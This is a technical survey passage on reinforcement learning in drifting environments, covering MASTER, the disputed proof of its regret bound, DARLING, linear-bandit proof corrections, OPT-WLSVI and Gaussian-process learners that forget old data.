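Trying out settings is slow because each trial takes a whole block. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) propose looking for changes directly and restarting only when there is evidence of one. Their method, MASTER, adds a schedule and two tests to a base algorithm designed for a fixed environment. A round is one step in a bandit and one episode in an episodic MDP, and rewards are scaled to between 0 and 1.

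The base algorithm must announce an estimate $\tilde f_t$ of the best achievable reward at the start of each round. Write $f_t^*$ for the true best expected reward, $R_t$ for the reward received, and $B_{1:t}$ for the drift since the base algorithm started. With high probability, and without knowing the drift, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\tilde f_t\ \ge\ \min_{\tau\le t}f_\tau^*-B_{1:t},\qquad \frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big(\tilde f_\tau-R_\tau\big)\ \le\ \rho(t)+B_{1:t}$$

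for as long as $B_{1:t}$ is at most $\rho(t)$. Here $\rho(t)$ is the algorithm's average regret per round in a fixed environment, usually of order $1/\sqrt t$. In a fixed environment, the first condition makes the estimate optimistic, and the second requires the rewards to catch up with it. Wei and Luo believe that every learner based on optimistic confidence bounds meets both conditions, if $B_{1:t}$ measures drift in suitable units. For an MDP this means multiplying changes in transitions by a factor that reflects their effect on reward.

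The regret is the sum of two gaps, $f_t^* - \tilde f_t$ and $\tilde f_t - R_t$. The learner can observe only the second. The first grows when a policy it has stopped using becomes the best one.

MASTER handles this by starting fresh copies of the base algorithm, which have no past data steering them away from the neglected policy. It works in blocks of $2^n$ rounds. For every shorter length $2^m$, it divides the block into slots of that length and starts a copy in each slot with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$. One copy always spans the whole block. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round acts and learns, while the others pause. For a block of 1,024 rounds and $\rho(t)$ proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the schedule includes the following copies, calculated from the formula.

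| Length of copy | Slots | Chance of a copy in each slot | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 64 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 |

Short copies can detect only large changes, because 16 noisy rewards are too few to detect a small improvement, but they start often and so detect large changes early. Long copies detect the small changes. The probabilities keep the extra regret low. A copy of length $2^m$ has regret of about $\sqrt{2^m}$, and at these probabilities the copies in each row of the table add about 32 in total, the square root of the block length. With 11 lengths, the whole schedule multiplies the regret of a single copy by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the block length.

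Let $U_t$ be the lowest estimate output so far in the block, and let $\hat\rho(t)=6(\log_2T+1)\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(t)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. MASTER runs two tests.

- Test 1 applies when a copy of length $2^m$ ends. It signals a change if the average reward over the copy's interval is at least $U_t+9\hat\rho(2^m)$.
- Test 2 applies in every round. It signals a change if the average of $\tilde f_\tau-R_\tau$ since the start of the block is at least $3\hat\rho(t')$, where $t'$ is the number of rounds in the block so far.

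In a fixed environment, no policy can earn more than $U_t$ in the long run, so a reward well above $U_t$ means that something has improved. Test 2 detects the opposite case, where the learner earns less than the estimates predict. When the cutting machine's risk of misalignment jumps, the fast policy's reward falls, and Test 2 is meant to detect that drop. If new bearings later bring the risk back down, a controller that has switched to the slow policy cannot detect the improvement. Only a fresh copy that tries the fast setting again can earn more than $U_t$ and trigger Test 1.

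After a signal, MASTER discards everything and begins again with a block of one round. If a block ends without a signal, the next is twice as long. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the environment, Wei and Luo derive a regret of order

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{(L+1)\,T},\;\; B^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\Big\}$$

with neither the number of changes $L$ nor the budget $B$ as input. The learner gets whichever expression is smaller. The first is an improvement even on methods that know $L$, because fixed restart intervals and fixed windows achieve $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best. It is of the same order as the regret of a learner that knows the moments of change and restarts only then.

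With a Q-learner as the base, the drift expression for an episodic MDP contains $H^{5/3}$, compared with $H$ for RestartQ-UCB. Mao and colleagues also object that the design is complicated and uses a lot of memory. At most one copy of each length is in progress at any time, so a run of a million rounds needs up to about 20 sets of estimates.

### What MASTER needs when there are no resets

In a continuing MDP, a paused copy may resume in a different state from the one it left, but this happens rarely and adds little regret. The serious difficulty is that averaging data from several easy environments can produce a model of a hard one, the same problem that motivates confidence widening.

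Wei and Luo let the base algorithm find the smallest widening $\eta$ that works, instead of fixing it in advance. At the start of each episode, the algorithm plans with $\eta=1/T$. While the range of head starts between states in the resulting model is more than twice an assumed diameter, it doubles $\eta$ and plans again. It also adds up the widening used at every step and signals a restart when the sum passes a limit that grows as $\sqrt t$, which gives MASTER a third trigger besides the two tests.

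The cutting machine is one of the environments that need no widening, so $\eta$ would stay at $1/T$, whereas SWUCRL2-CW sets it to about 0.032 at every step.

If the learner knows the largest diameter $D$ that the environment will have, the regret is of order

$$\min\Big\{D\,S\sqrt{A(L+1)T},\;\; D\,S^{2/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}+D\,S\sqrt{AT}\Big\}$$

without knowledge of $L$ or $B$. The powers of $B$ and $T$ in the drift expression match the lower bound, which SWUCRL2-CW fails to do even when it knows $B$.

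When the widening passes its limit, a learner that doesn't know $D$ can't tell whether the environment has drifted or the assumed diameter is too small. Knowing $B$ helps it tell the difference, because $B$ limits how many restarts drift can cause. The learner starts with an assumed diameter of 1 and doubles it whenever the number of separate runs between restarts exceeds $1+3\,(B^2T/S^2A)^{1/3}$, which is about 52 for the machine over a million steps. Knowing $L$ works the same way. Each version achieves only the expression for the quantity it knows.

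If the learner knows none of the three, Wei and Luo use BORL on top to choose the settings, which adds a term of order $D\,(S^2A)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ to the regret. They leave open whether any algorithm can avoid this term. So without resets or prior information, the best power of $T$ for a fixed budget is the same as for BORL alone.

### Thresholds that rewards cannot reach

MASTER's tests compare average rewards with thresholds that contain large constants. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither test statistic can exceed 1. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) prove in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that crossing the thresholds therefore requires a run of at least 1.24 billion rounds. With the specific $\rho$ that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the minimum is 143 billion rounds for two arms. If the statistics span a range of only 0.1, it is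 about 313 billion.

The figure of 1.24 billion rounds applies to Test 1. The threshold for Test 2 is a third as high, and the same calculation gives about 80 million rounds. Both figures assume a failure probability $\delta$ close to 1, which no one would choose. With $\delta=1/T$, Test 1 needs about 7 billion rounds. (These three figures are calculated from the formulas for the thresholds.) The correction for Test 2 is too small to help MASTER in runs of ordinary length, but it makes falls in reward detectable much earlier than improvements.

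Gerogiannis and colleagues also show that MASTER's regret bound is at least

$$24\,(\log_2T+1)\,\log(T)\,\sqrt T\,\big(1+15\log T\big),$$

which exceeds $T$ until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. Unlike the constants in the earlier bounds, which may come only from the proofs, MASTER's are part of the algorithm, and a test that can't signal a change never restarts the learner. An engineer could lower the thresholds, but the proof would no longer apply.

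Their experiments used a bandit with five arms, runs of up to 100,000 steps and 4,000 repetitions. In one problem, each change moved a random set of arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the other, each change made the worst arm the best by 0.005 to 0.05. They compared MASTER with several learners, including one by Besson and colleagues (2022) that runs a statistical change detector on each arm and regularly tries every arm so that the detectors have data. The table gives the average number of changes each method declared in runs of 100,000 steps with evenly spaced changes.

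| True changes | MASTER, either problem | Detector, large changes | Detector, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |

MASTER was certain to detect no changes, because over 100,000 steps the lowest threshold that either of its tests reaches is about 11.5, and the test statistic can't exceed 1. In the first problem, it had about the same regret as a learner that restarts at random with probability 5% at every step. The methods with change detectors had the lowest regret in both problems, although they missed most of the small changes.

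Gerogiannis and colleagues ran MASTER with a fixed block length instead of letting the blocks grow. This may have affected the regret, but it can't explain the missing signals, because shorter blocks only raise the thresholds. They also didn't test any MDP with more than one state.

### A disputed proof

A later paper by the same group, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), raises a more basic objection and reports an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER uses independent random draws to decide which copies to run. A lemma on which the rest of the analysis depends conditions on an event that changes the distribution of these draws, but then calculates a probability for them using the original distribution. Gerogiannis and colleagues add that removing the condition doesn't give the stated probability either, and that to their knowledge the error can't be fixed.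 They also extend their calculation of the thresholds to episodic MDPs, where MASTER would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its tests could signal a change.

If they are right, MASTER's bound is unproved, though it may still be true. This matters less for bandits than for MDPs, because Wei and Luo themselves credit two 2019 papers with achieving near-optimal bandit regret without prior knowledge, by a different method. The continuing version of MASTER relies on the same random schedule, so whether it matches the lower bound's powers of $B$ and $T$ is also in doubt. Ding and colleagues built on MASTER's approach for their risk-sensitive learners, including a model-based one, so their bounds for an unknown budget may also need checking. BORL and Double-Restart Q-UCB don't use MASTER's schedule, so their guarantees, which include the extra $T^{3/4}$, still hold.

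### Testing the model instead of the reward

MASTER's two tests use only rewards. This suits the goal of low regret, because a change that doesn't affect rewards needs no response. But a world model can become badly wrong while the rewards stay the same. Suppose the machine's risk of misalignment at the fast setting rises from 5% to 10%, and a better technician raises the success rate of servicing from 25% to 50%. Both transition probabilities have doubled, but the machine is still aligned five steps in six and the fast policy still earns 0.75, so there is no change in reward for either test to detect.

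DARLING, the method the 2026 paper is named after, tests the transitions as well. It runs an ordinary learner for episodic problems and, at regular intervals, inserts a probing episode in which it chooses actions at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to look for changes. For every combination of state, action and step, it keeps one record of rewards and one record for each possible next state, entering a 1 if the transition led to that state and a 0 otherwise. A detector checks each record for a shift in its average, and DARLING restarts the learner if the detector finds one.

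A suitable detector is the generalized likelihood ratio test, which the group describes in its work on bandits. It tries every way of splitting a record of $n$ observations into an earlier part of length $k$ and a later part, and calculates

$$k\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n}\big)+(n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n}\big).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average over the part its subscript indicates, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability fits data generated by another. The result is large when two averages fit the record much better than one. Suppose 400 fast runs with 20 misalignments are followed by 400 with 60. The value at the true split is then 11.6, so the data are about 100,000 times as likely with two rates as with one. The detector signals a change when the value passes a threshold that grows slowly with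 the number of observations.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that for $L$ abrupt changes, DARLING with a suitable base learner has regret of order $H\sqrt{SALT}$ (counting steps rather than episodes, as the paper does), and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. They describe the method as model-free because its base learner keeps no transition model. But its detector keeps $S^2AH$ transition records, one for each probability in such a model, so the method loses the memory advantage of Q-learning.

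The guarantee requires that changes be far enough apart for the detector to collect data between them, and that the probing episodes be able to reach the places where changes happen. The second condition can be hard to meet. In a task like the combination lock, with two actions per state, each further step along a path halves the chance that random actions are still correct, so few probing episodes would reach the payoffs at the end.

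In October 2026, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues published the bandit counterpart, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. Their method combines any standard bandit algorithm with forced exploration and a change detector. They repeat that MASTER's published proof is invalid and report lower regret than earlier methods in nine types of bandit problem. Their regret theorem again assumes that changes are abrupt, large enough to detect and far enough apart. For gradual drift, they identify conditions under which the method should do well and support them with experiments. Neither paper bounds regret in terms of $B$, so neither replaces MASTER's claim for a machine that wears a little at every step.

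### The price of not knowing

Any learner that looks for changes has to spend some reward on looking. A preprint by Zhang, which concerns only bandits, calculates how much for the simplest case. Rewards are free of noise, and at most one of the inferior arms may improve at an unknown time. The learner knows the size of the gap, $g$. Let $n=A-1$, and let $r$ be the regret that the learner accepts if nothing ever changes. For runs of at least $16A$ steps, the lowest regret it can guarantee if an arm does improve is then of order

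$$\min\left\{gT,\;\; g\sqrt{nT}+\frac{g^2nT}{r+gn}\right\}.$$

The last fraction is easy to derive for two arms. Each check of the inferior arm costs $g$, so the learner can afford $r/g$ checks, spaced $gT/r$ steps apart. An improvement can go unnoticed for about that long, at a cost of $g$ per step, which comes to $g^2T/r$. With a gap of 0.5 and a million steps, a learner that accepts a regret of 10 in a fixed environment risks about 24,000 if an arm improves. Accepting 100 reduces the risk to about 3,000. (These figures leave out the constants.)

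No fixed amount of checking suits every budget. A learner that knows the rewards will never change can try each arm once and commit to the best, for a regret of order $A$. If it knows that $B$ is 1, it can achieve a regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$. Zhang proves that for any single policy, there is some budget at which its regret is at least order $(T/A)^{1/4}$ times that of the best policy that knows the budget. For two arms and a million steps, this factor is about 27. A policy that is worse by this factor in both cases would have a regret of about 53 instead of 2 when nothing changes, and about 38,000 instead of 1,400 when an arm improves.

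This doesn't contradict the 2019 results for bandits or the bound that Wei and Luo claim. Those bounds allow a regret of $\sqrt T$ even in a fixed environment, because noisy rewards make that much regret unavoidable in the worst case. Over a million steps, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, which is enough regret to allow many checks. For a fixed number of arms, the formula with $r=\sqrt T$ also gives a regret of order $\sqrt T$ after an improvement. The penalty for not knowing the budget appears only when an algorithm could learn a fixed environment with regret far below $\sqrt T$. Zhang leaves open how large this penalty is when rewards have a little noise.

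## Linear and Gaussian-process models for large and continuous environments

Nearly all the learners so far keep a separate estimate for every state and action. They have no information about a state until they visit it, and their regret bounds grow with $S$. This works for a cutting machine with two states but not for a robot with ten joints. The joints' angles and speeds make 20 numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten cells gives 10²⁰ states, almost none of which the robot will ever enter.

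In a large or continuous environment, a learner has to use what it saw in one state to predict what will happen in others. A common way to do this is regression, in which the learner describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of them. It then estimates $d$ weights from all its data, instead of a separate average for each of the $SA$ pairs.

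### How regression spreads stale data

An outdated observation affects only one entry in a table of counts, but in a regression it affects the weights and therefore the predictions for every state.

Suppose the cutting machine can run at any speed, and the risk of misalignment is 1% at speed 1, 2% at speed 2 and so on. The controller measures the risk at speed 1. Wear then adds one percentage point at every speed, after which the controller measures 3% at speed 2. A straight line through the two measurements predicts 7% at speed 4, where the true risk is now 5%. The error is twice the drift, and it occurs at a speed the controller has never tried. (This example and the next are arithmetic and come from no paper.)

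A tabular model's estimate is an average of past observations, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its bias can't exceed the drift inside the window. A regression's prediction is also a weighted sum of past observations, but some of the weights can be negative. At speed 4, for example, the new measurement has weight 3 and the old one has weight −2. When the absolute values of the weights add up to more than 1, the bias can be larger than the drift, sometimes several times larger.

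With more data, the effect can be much larger. For example, a cart's acceleration might equal the motor command times the motor's strength. The learner doesn't know this, and fits one weight for the command and another for the air temperature, which doesn't affect the acceleration. The command is +1 for 5,000 steps and −1 for the next 5,000. The temperature is 0.01 throughout, on a scale where 0 is normal and 1 is a very hot day. Halfway through, the motor loses 1% of its strength, so the acceleration is 1 in the first half and −0.99 in the second.

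The small surplus of forward acceleration looks constant, and temperature is the only feature that stayed constant, so the regression attributes the surplus to temperature. Least squares with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights gives temperature a weight of 0.25. On a very hot day, the model would predict an acceleration of 0.25 from the heat alone, an error 25 times as large as the drift. For a window of $W$ steps and a temperature of $1/\sqrt W$, the error is $\sqrt W/4$ times as large as the drift.

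The available bounds for regression therefore allow a bias of about $\sqrt W$ times the drift in the window. Sampling noise still adds about $T/\sqrt W$ to the regret, but staleness now adds about $BW^{3/2}$ instead of $BW$. Setting the two equal gives

$$W=\sqrt{\frac{T}{B}},\qquad \text{Regret}\approx B^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

This is also the rate of the table-based window method with widened confidence sets, although there the loss comes from the fixed widening.

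### The mistake in the linear-bandit proofs

For a time, theorists believed that regression carried no such penalty. The simplest case is the linear bandit, where an action with feature vector $x$ has an average reward of $x^\top\theta_t$, and the drift $B$ is the total length of the changes in the unknown weights $\theta_t$. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) claimed a regret of order $d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for a sliding window, which matches the lower bound they proved. Russac, Vernade and Cappé, in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), gave a similar analysis for a learner that discounts old data. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021), gave one for a learner that restarts, and Kim and Tewari, in *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019), gave one for learners that explore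 by adding random noise.

Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, found an error in the first of these proofs that the other three had reproduced. The proof studies the matrix

$$M=V^{-1}\sum_{\tau\le p}x_\tau x_\tau^{\top},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{\tau}x_\tau x_\tau^{\top},$$

where the sum in $V$ covers the whole window, the sum in $M$ covers only the part up to step $p$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the true weights change just after step $p$, then $M$ times that change is the resulting error in the learner's weights. Cheung and colleagues wanted to show that $M$ can't enlarge a change by more than a constant factor.

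Their argument needed $y^\top My$ to be at least zero for every vector $y$. They pointed out that $M$ has the same characteristic polynomial, and so the same eigenvalues, as a symmetric matrix with this property. But $M$ itself is usually not symmetric, and for such a matrix the eigenvalues don't settle the question. Touati and Vincent give a counterexample with two observations, of the actions (1, 0) and (1, 1). With $\lambda=1$ and $p$ at the first observation,

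$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\-0.2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and $y=(1,5)$ gives $y^\top My=-0.6$. The cart shows how much this can matter. There, $M$ turns a change of 0.01 in the weight of the motor command into an error of 0.25 in the weight of the temperature, although all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1.

Touati and Vincent repair the proof by bounding the error in each prediction directly. Their bound is the drift in the window times $\sqrt{dW/\lambda}$, and choosing the best window gives a regret of order $d^{7/8}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. They credit Peng Zhao with noticing the gap first. Zhao and colleagues reach the same rate in the corrected version of their paper, and also prove that the original claim can't be fixed. They construct an example in which the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector grows with the square root of the amount of data. Kim and Tewari now state the slower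 rate as well. Cheung and colleagues kept their original rate by also assuming that the actions are orthogonal, so that each observation gives information about only one weight, as in a tabular model.

### OPT-WLSVI

The same correction applies when actions also change the state. Touati and Vincent study linear MDPs, where

$$r_t(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_t,\qquad p_t(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_t(s').$$

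The learner knows the features $\phi(s,a)$ but not $\theta_t$ or $\mu_t$, which drift from one episode to the next. Every policy's Q-values are also linear in the features, so the learner needs only $d$ weights for each step of an episode, however many states there are.

Their algorithm, OPT-WLSVI, forgets gradually. Before each episode $t$, it starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

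$$\sum_{\tau<t}\omega^{\,t-1-\tau}\Big(r_\tau+V_{h+1}(s'_\tau)-\phi_\tau^\top w\Big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where $\phi_\tau$, $r_\tau$ and $s'_\tau$ are the features, reward and next state it recorded at step $h$ of episode $\tau$, and $V_{h+1}$ is its current estimate of the reward obtainable from the next step on. The discount $\omega$ is slightly below 1, so each episode counts for a little less than the one after it. The algorithm then adds a bonus to the Q-value of any action whose features are rare in the recent data, and follows the policy with the highest Q-values. Because old data fade, the bonus for a neglected action grows again, and the learner eventually retries it.

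Touati and Vincent set $\log(1/\omega)=\sqrt{B/(dK)}$ for a run of $K$ episodes. With 10 features, a drift of 10 and 10,000 episodes, $\omega$ is 0.99 and an observation loses half its weight after 69 episodes. They prove a regret of order

$$d^{5/4}H^2B^{1/4}K^{3/4},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For the same example with five-step episodes, this falls below the largest possible reward only after about 600 million episodes, even without constants and logarithms. (The figures are calculated from the formulas.) If the learner doesn't know $B$, the trial-and-error method BORL can choose $\omega$ without changing the order of the regret.

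OPT-WLSVI is formally model-free, but Touati and Vincent show that the Q-values it computes by regression are the same as those from planning with an estimated reward function and estimated transitions, plus the bonus. Their proof compares this implied model with a weighted average of all the MDPs the learner has encountered. Drift therefore biases this learner much as it would bias one that stored a transition model explicitly.

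Discounting doesn't achieve a better regret rate than restarts or windows. Touati and Vincent expect discounting to work better for gradual drift and restarts to work better for abrupt changes, and they cite bandit experiments by Zhao and colleagues in support.

### Whether regression has to be slower

The corrected proofs left open whether a linear learner could still achieve the exponent of 2/3. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (July 2026) shows that it can for linear bandits.

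The method restarts every $W$ steps and treats the drift within a block as a small flaw in a fixed model. If the weights move by at most $\varepsilon$ during a block, the rewards stay within about $\varepsilon$ of those of one unchanging linear function. The base learner tolerates such a flaw. Its regret over $W$ steps is at most of order

$$d\sqrt W+\sqrt d\,W\varepsilon.$$

A flaw of size $\varepsilon$ thus costs about $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ per step, however long the block is, and the extra factor of $\sqrt W$ never appears. Adding up the blocks gives $dT/\sqrt W+\sqrt d\,BW$. The best block length is $(\sqrt d\,T/B)^{2/3}$, and the regret is of order

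$$d\sqrt T+d^{5/6}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the drift term is about 147,000 for 10 features, a million steps and a drift of 10, while the corrected bound for windows and discounting is about 422,000. The drift term is now only a factor of $d^{1/6}$ above the lower bound.

The slower rate appears to come from the analysis of windowed and discounted least squares rather than from linear drift itself, which would explain why the faster rate is possible. That analysis bounds the error in the weights at every moment, so it counts errors that never affect a decision. In the cart example, a wrong weight for temperature does no harm until a hot day, when the learner's predictions fail and the new data correct the weight. The new method, however, must know the total drift in advance to set its block length.

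The question is less settled for linear models with states. Touati and Vincent credit MASTER, which uses copies of a base learner to look for changes, as the first method to reach $T^{2/3}$ regret in linear MDPs, but MASTER's proof is in dispute. In linear mixture MDPs, a related class, the transition probabilities are a weighted mix of $d$ known models. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) cites a lower bound of order $d^{5/6}B^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ for this class and a sliding-window method with regret of order $HdB^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which leaves the same gap between exponents of $2/3$ and $3/4$ in $T$.

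### Nonlinear value functions

Linear methods require features that make the true environment linear, and a designer may not be able to find any. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with a model-free algorithm called SW-OPEA. It searches a given class of value functions, keeps those that fit the last $W$ episodes nearly as well as the best fit, with an allowance for the drift in that window, and follows the most optimistic one. For a table of states, the part of its regret that comes from drifting transitions is of order $H(SA)^{3/4}v_{\max}^{1/4}T$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest average drift per episode over any stretch of the run. Since a stretch can be a single episode, $v_{\max}$ is in effect the largest one-episode change. The bound is therefore suited to slow wear and is not very informative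 for an environment with one large jump. The algorithm also requires the drift in each window as an input, and the whole reward function after each episode. Feng and colleagues calculate that a restarted least-squares method by Zhou and colleagues (2022) has the better power of 1/3 on the drift but worse factors for the number of states and the length of an episode. Searching the whole class of functions takes a lot of computation, so the journal version, *Towards General Function Approximation in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Yin and colleagues), adds a method that restarts, needs less computation and has the same dependence on drift.

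### Gaussian-process dynamics

Iten and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, learn the dynamics themselves. Their setting is a physical system whose state $x$ and control input $u$ are lists of real numbers. In episode $n$, the system moves according to

$$x_{t+1}=f_n(x_t,u_t)+\text{noise},$$

where the unknown function $f_n$ stays fixed within an episode and may change between episodes. A run has $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, and $W$ now counts episodes of retained data.

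Their theory models $f_n$ with a Gaussian process, a form of regression that needs no list of features. A function $k(z,z')$, called the kernel, states how similar two inputs $z=(x,u)$ and $z'$ are, and the model assumes that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. After observing outcomes $y$, it predicts, for each coordinate of the next state, a mean $\mu(z)$ and a variance $s^2(z)$:

$$\mu(z)=k(z)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(z)=k(z,z)-k(z)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k(z).$$

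Here $k(z)$ lists the similarity of $z$ to each past input, $K$ contains the similarities of the past inputs to one another, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The outcomes $y$ appear in the mean but not in the variance. The variance depends only on which inputs the learner has tried, so it falls with every new observation near $z$, even if the new outcome contradicts all the old ones. Suppose a motor responds to a certain command with a speed of 1, and after a fault with a speed of 0.5. The learner has observed 50 responses before the fault and 50 after it, with a noise of 0.1. With a prior variance of 1, the model predicts a speed of 0.75 and reports a standard deviation of 0.01. The true value is 25 standard deviations away. (This is arithmetic on the two formulas.)

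An honest error bound therefore needs a separate term for drift. Iten and colleagues adapt one from work on bandits. With high probability, for every input and episode,

$$\big|f_n(z)-\mu(z)\big|\ \le\ \beta\,s(z)+\xi\,B_n,\qquad \xi=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)\,W\gamma_W},$$

for each coordinate, with a kernel that never exceeds 1. $B_n$ is the drift of the dynamics over the retained episodes. The factor $\beta$ sets the width of the ordinary confidence interval. $\gamma_W$ is the maximum information gain, a measure of how much $W$ episodes of data could reveal about the dynamics, and plays much the same role as the number of features in a linear model. It grows only as a power of the logarithm of the amount of data for the commonly used squared exponential kernel.

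The factor $\xi$ grows as $\sqrt W$, the same penalty as in linear regression. The bound can also be very loose. In an invented example with a noise of 0.1, 20 retained episodes and $\gamma_W=10$, $\xi$ is about 2,800, so a drift of 0.001 could shift a prediction by 2.8. The formula counts episodes, although the regression uses all $WH$ observations in them, so $\xi$ should probably also contain $\sqrt H$. This wouldn't change the rate at which regret grows with $N$.

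### Planning without knowing the drift

Iten and colleagues relate errors in the dynamics to lost reward by comparing a policy's reward in the real system with its reward in the model. The difference is at most the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the model's uncertainty along the policy's path, so it is larger for policies that visit poorly known states. The other comes from drift and is the same for every policy.

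The learner can therefore ignore the drift term when it plans, because adding the same amount to every policy's score doesn't change which one is best. It chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\text{predicted reward}+\lambda\times\text{predicted uncertainty along the path},$$

where $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the learner favours exploration. This is the optimism of UCRL2 in another form, with a bonus for uncertainty instead of a search through a confidence set.

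The method therefore needs neither the drift allowance of Variation-aware UCRL nor the fixed widening of SWUCRL2-CW. As with the other episodic learners, this depends on the reset at the start of every episode, which limits the regret a wrong prediction can cause. The paper describes extending the theory to systems that run continuously as an "important open problem".

The learner forgets in one of two ways. R-OMBRL empties its data buffer every $W$ episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps the latest $W$ episodes. In both cases, the regret is at most of order

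$$N\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_W^3}{W}}+\gamma_W\,W^{3/2}B,$$

without logarithms and factors of the episode length. The first term is the regret from learning with limited data, and the second is the regret from drift. Apart from $\gamma_W$, these are the two terms of the linear calculation.

Iten and colleagues choose $W$ in proportion to $\gamma_N^{1/4}\sqrt N$, which gives a regret of order

$$\gamma_N^{11/8}\,(1+B)\,N^{3/4}.$$

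This choice doesn't require the drift budget $B$, but the bound then grows in proportion to $B$. The bound is sublinear in $N$ only if $B$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/4}$. Iten and colleagues give the example of a drift that grows as $\log N$. If a machine wears at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $N$, which is too fast for a sublinear bound.

A designer who knows $B$ can lower the regret to order $\gamma^{11/8}B^{1/4}N^{3/4}$ by balancing the two terms, which gives a reset period of $W\approx\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt{N/B}$. (The paper doesn't include this step.) For 10,000 episodes and a drift of 10, leaving $\gamma$ aside, the reset period falls from 100 episodes to 32, and the part of the regret bound that depends on $B$ and $N$ falls from 11,000 to about 1,800. If the system drifts by a steady amount $v$ per episode, the balanced reset period is about $1/\sqrt v$ episodes and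 the regret per episode is about $v^{1/4}$, however long the run lasts.

If the learner never forgets, $W$ equals $N$ and the drift term grows as $N^{3/2}$, faster than the largest possible regret. Iten and colleagues infer that limiting the influence of old data is necessary under persistent drift. An upper bound alone can't prove this, since it shows only that the guarantee fails without forgetting. Iten and colleagues also call their result the first of its kind for continuous spaces and nonlinear dynamics, but Touati and Vincent mention an earlier regret guarantee by Domingues and colleagues (2020) for continuous environments whose rewards and transitions vary smoothly from state to state.

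### Weakening actuators in simulation

The first experiment uses the Gaussian-process version, to which the theorem applies. The learner swings up a pendulum, and from episode 10 its motor's maximum torque falls rapidly to half the original value. Iten and colleagues averaged the results over five runs. SOMBRL, which keeps all its data but is otherwise the same algorithm, continued to plan for the stronger motor, and its regret grew linearly after the change. R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL both recovered.

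The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so Iten and colleagues use neural networks for larger systems. They train an ensemble of five networks on the retained data and treat their disagreement as the model's uncertainty. They also periodically apply a soft reset, which moves the parameters of the model and the policy 20% of the way toward fresh random values. Stronger resets hurt performance, mainly by damaging the policy and less by damaging the model.

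They tested these versions on the pendulum and on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In each, actuator strength decays exponentially toward a lower limit. The table gives the number of episodes that 63% of the total drop takes, calculated from the decay rates, and the window that Iten and colleagues used.

| System | Slow decay | Medium decay | Fast decay | Window or reset period |
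|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 500 | 200 | 143 | 200 |
| Hopper | 500 | 200 | 143 | 200 |

Both forgetting methods had much lower regret than SOMBRL on all three systems and at all three rates. Iten and colleagues measured regret against policies that they trained separately at fixed actuator strengths until the policies stopped improving.

Iten and colleagues also tested five other simulated systems that were unchanged at first. For example, the actuators of the four-legged Ant began weakening toward 30% of their original strength at episode 400, and those of an inverted double pendulum toward 25% at episode 200. All the methods performed alike during the 200 to 2,000 episodes before the decay began, so forgetting did little harm over that period. Once the decay began, SOMBRL accumulated substantially more regret.

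The theorem doesn't cover the neural-network versions, because no one has proved that disagreement within such an ensemble bounds its error. Iten and colleagues tuned the windows for each system rather than deriving them from the theory, and for all three systems in the table the window equals the time scale of the medium decay. An engineer who doesn't know how fast a machine will wear can't tune a window this way. However, the same windows also worked for the slow and fast decays, which suggests the choice doesn't have to be precise.

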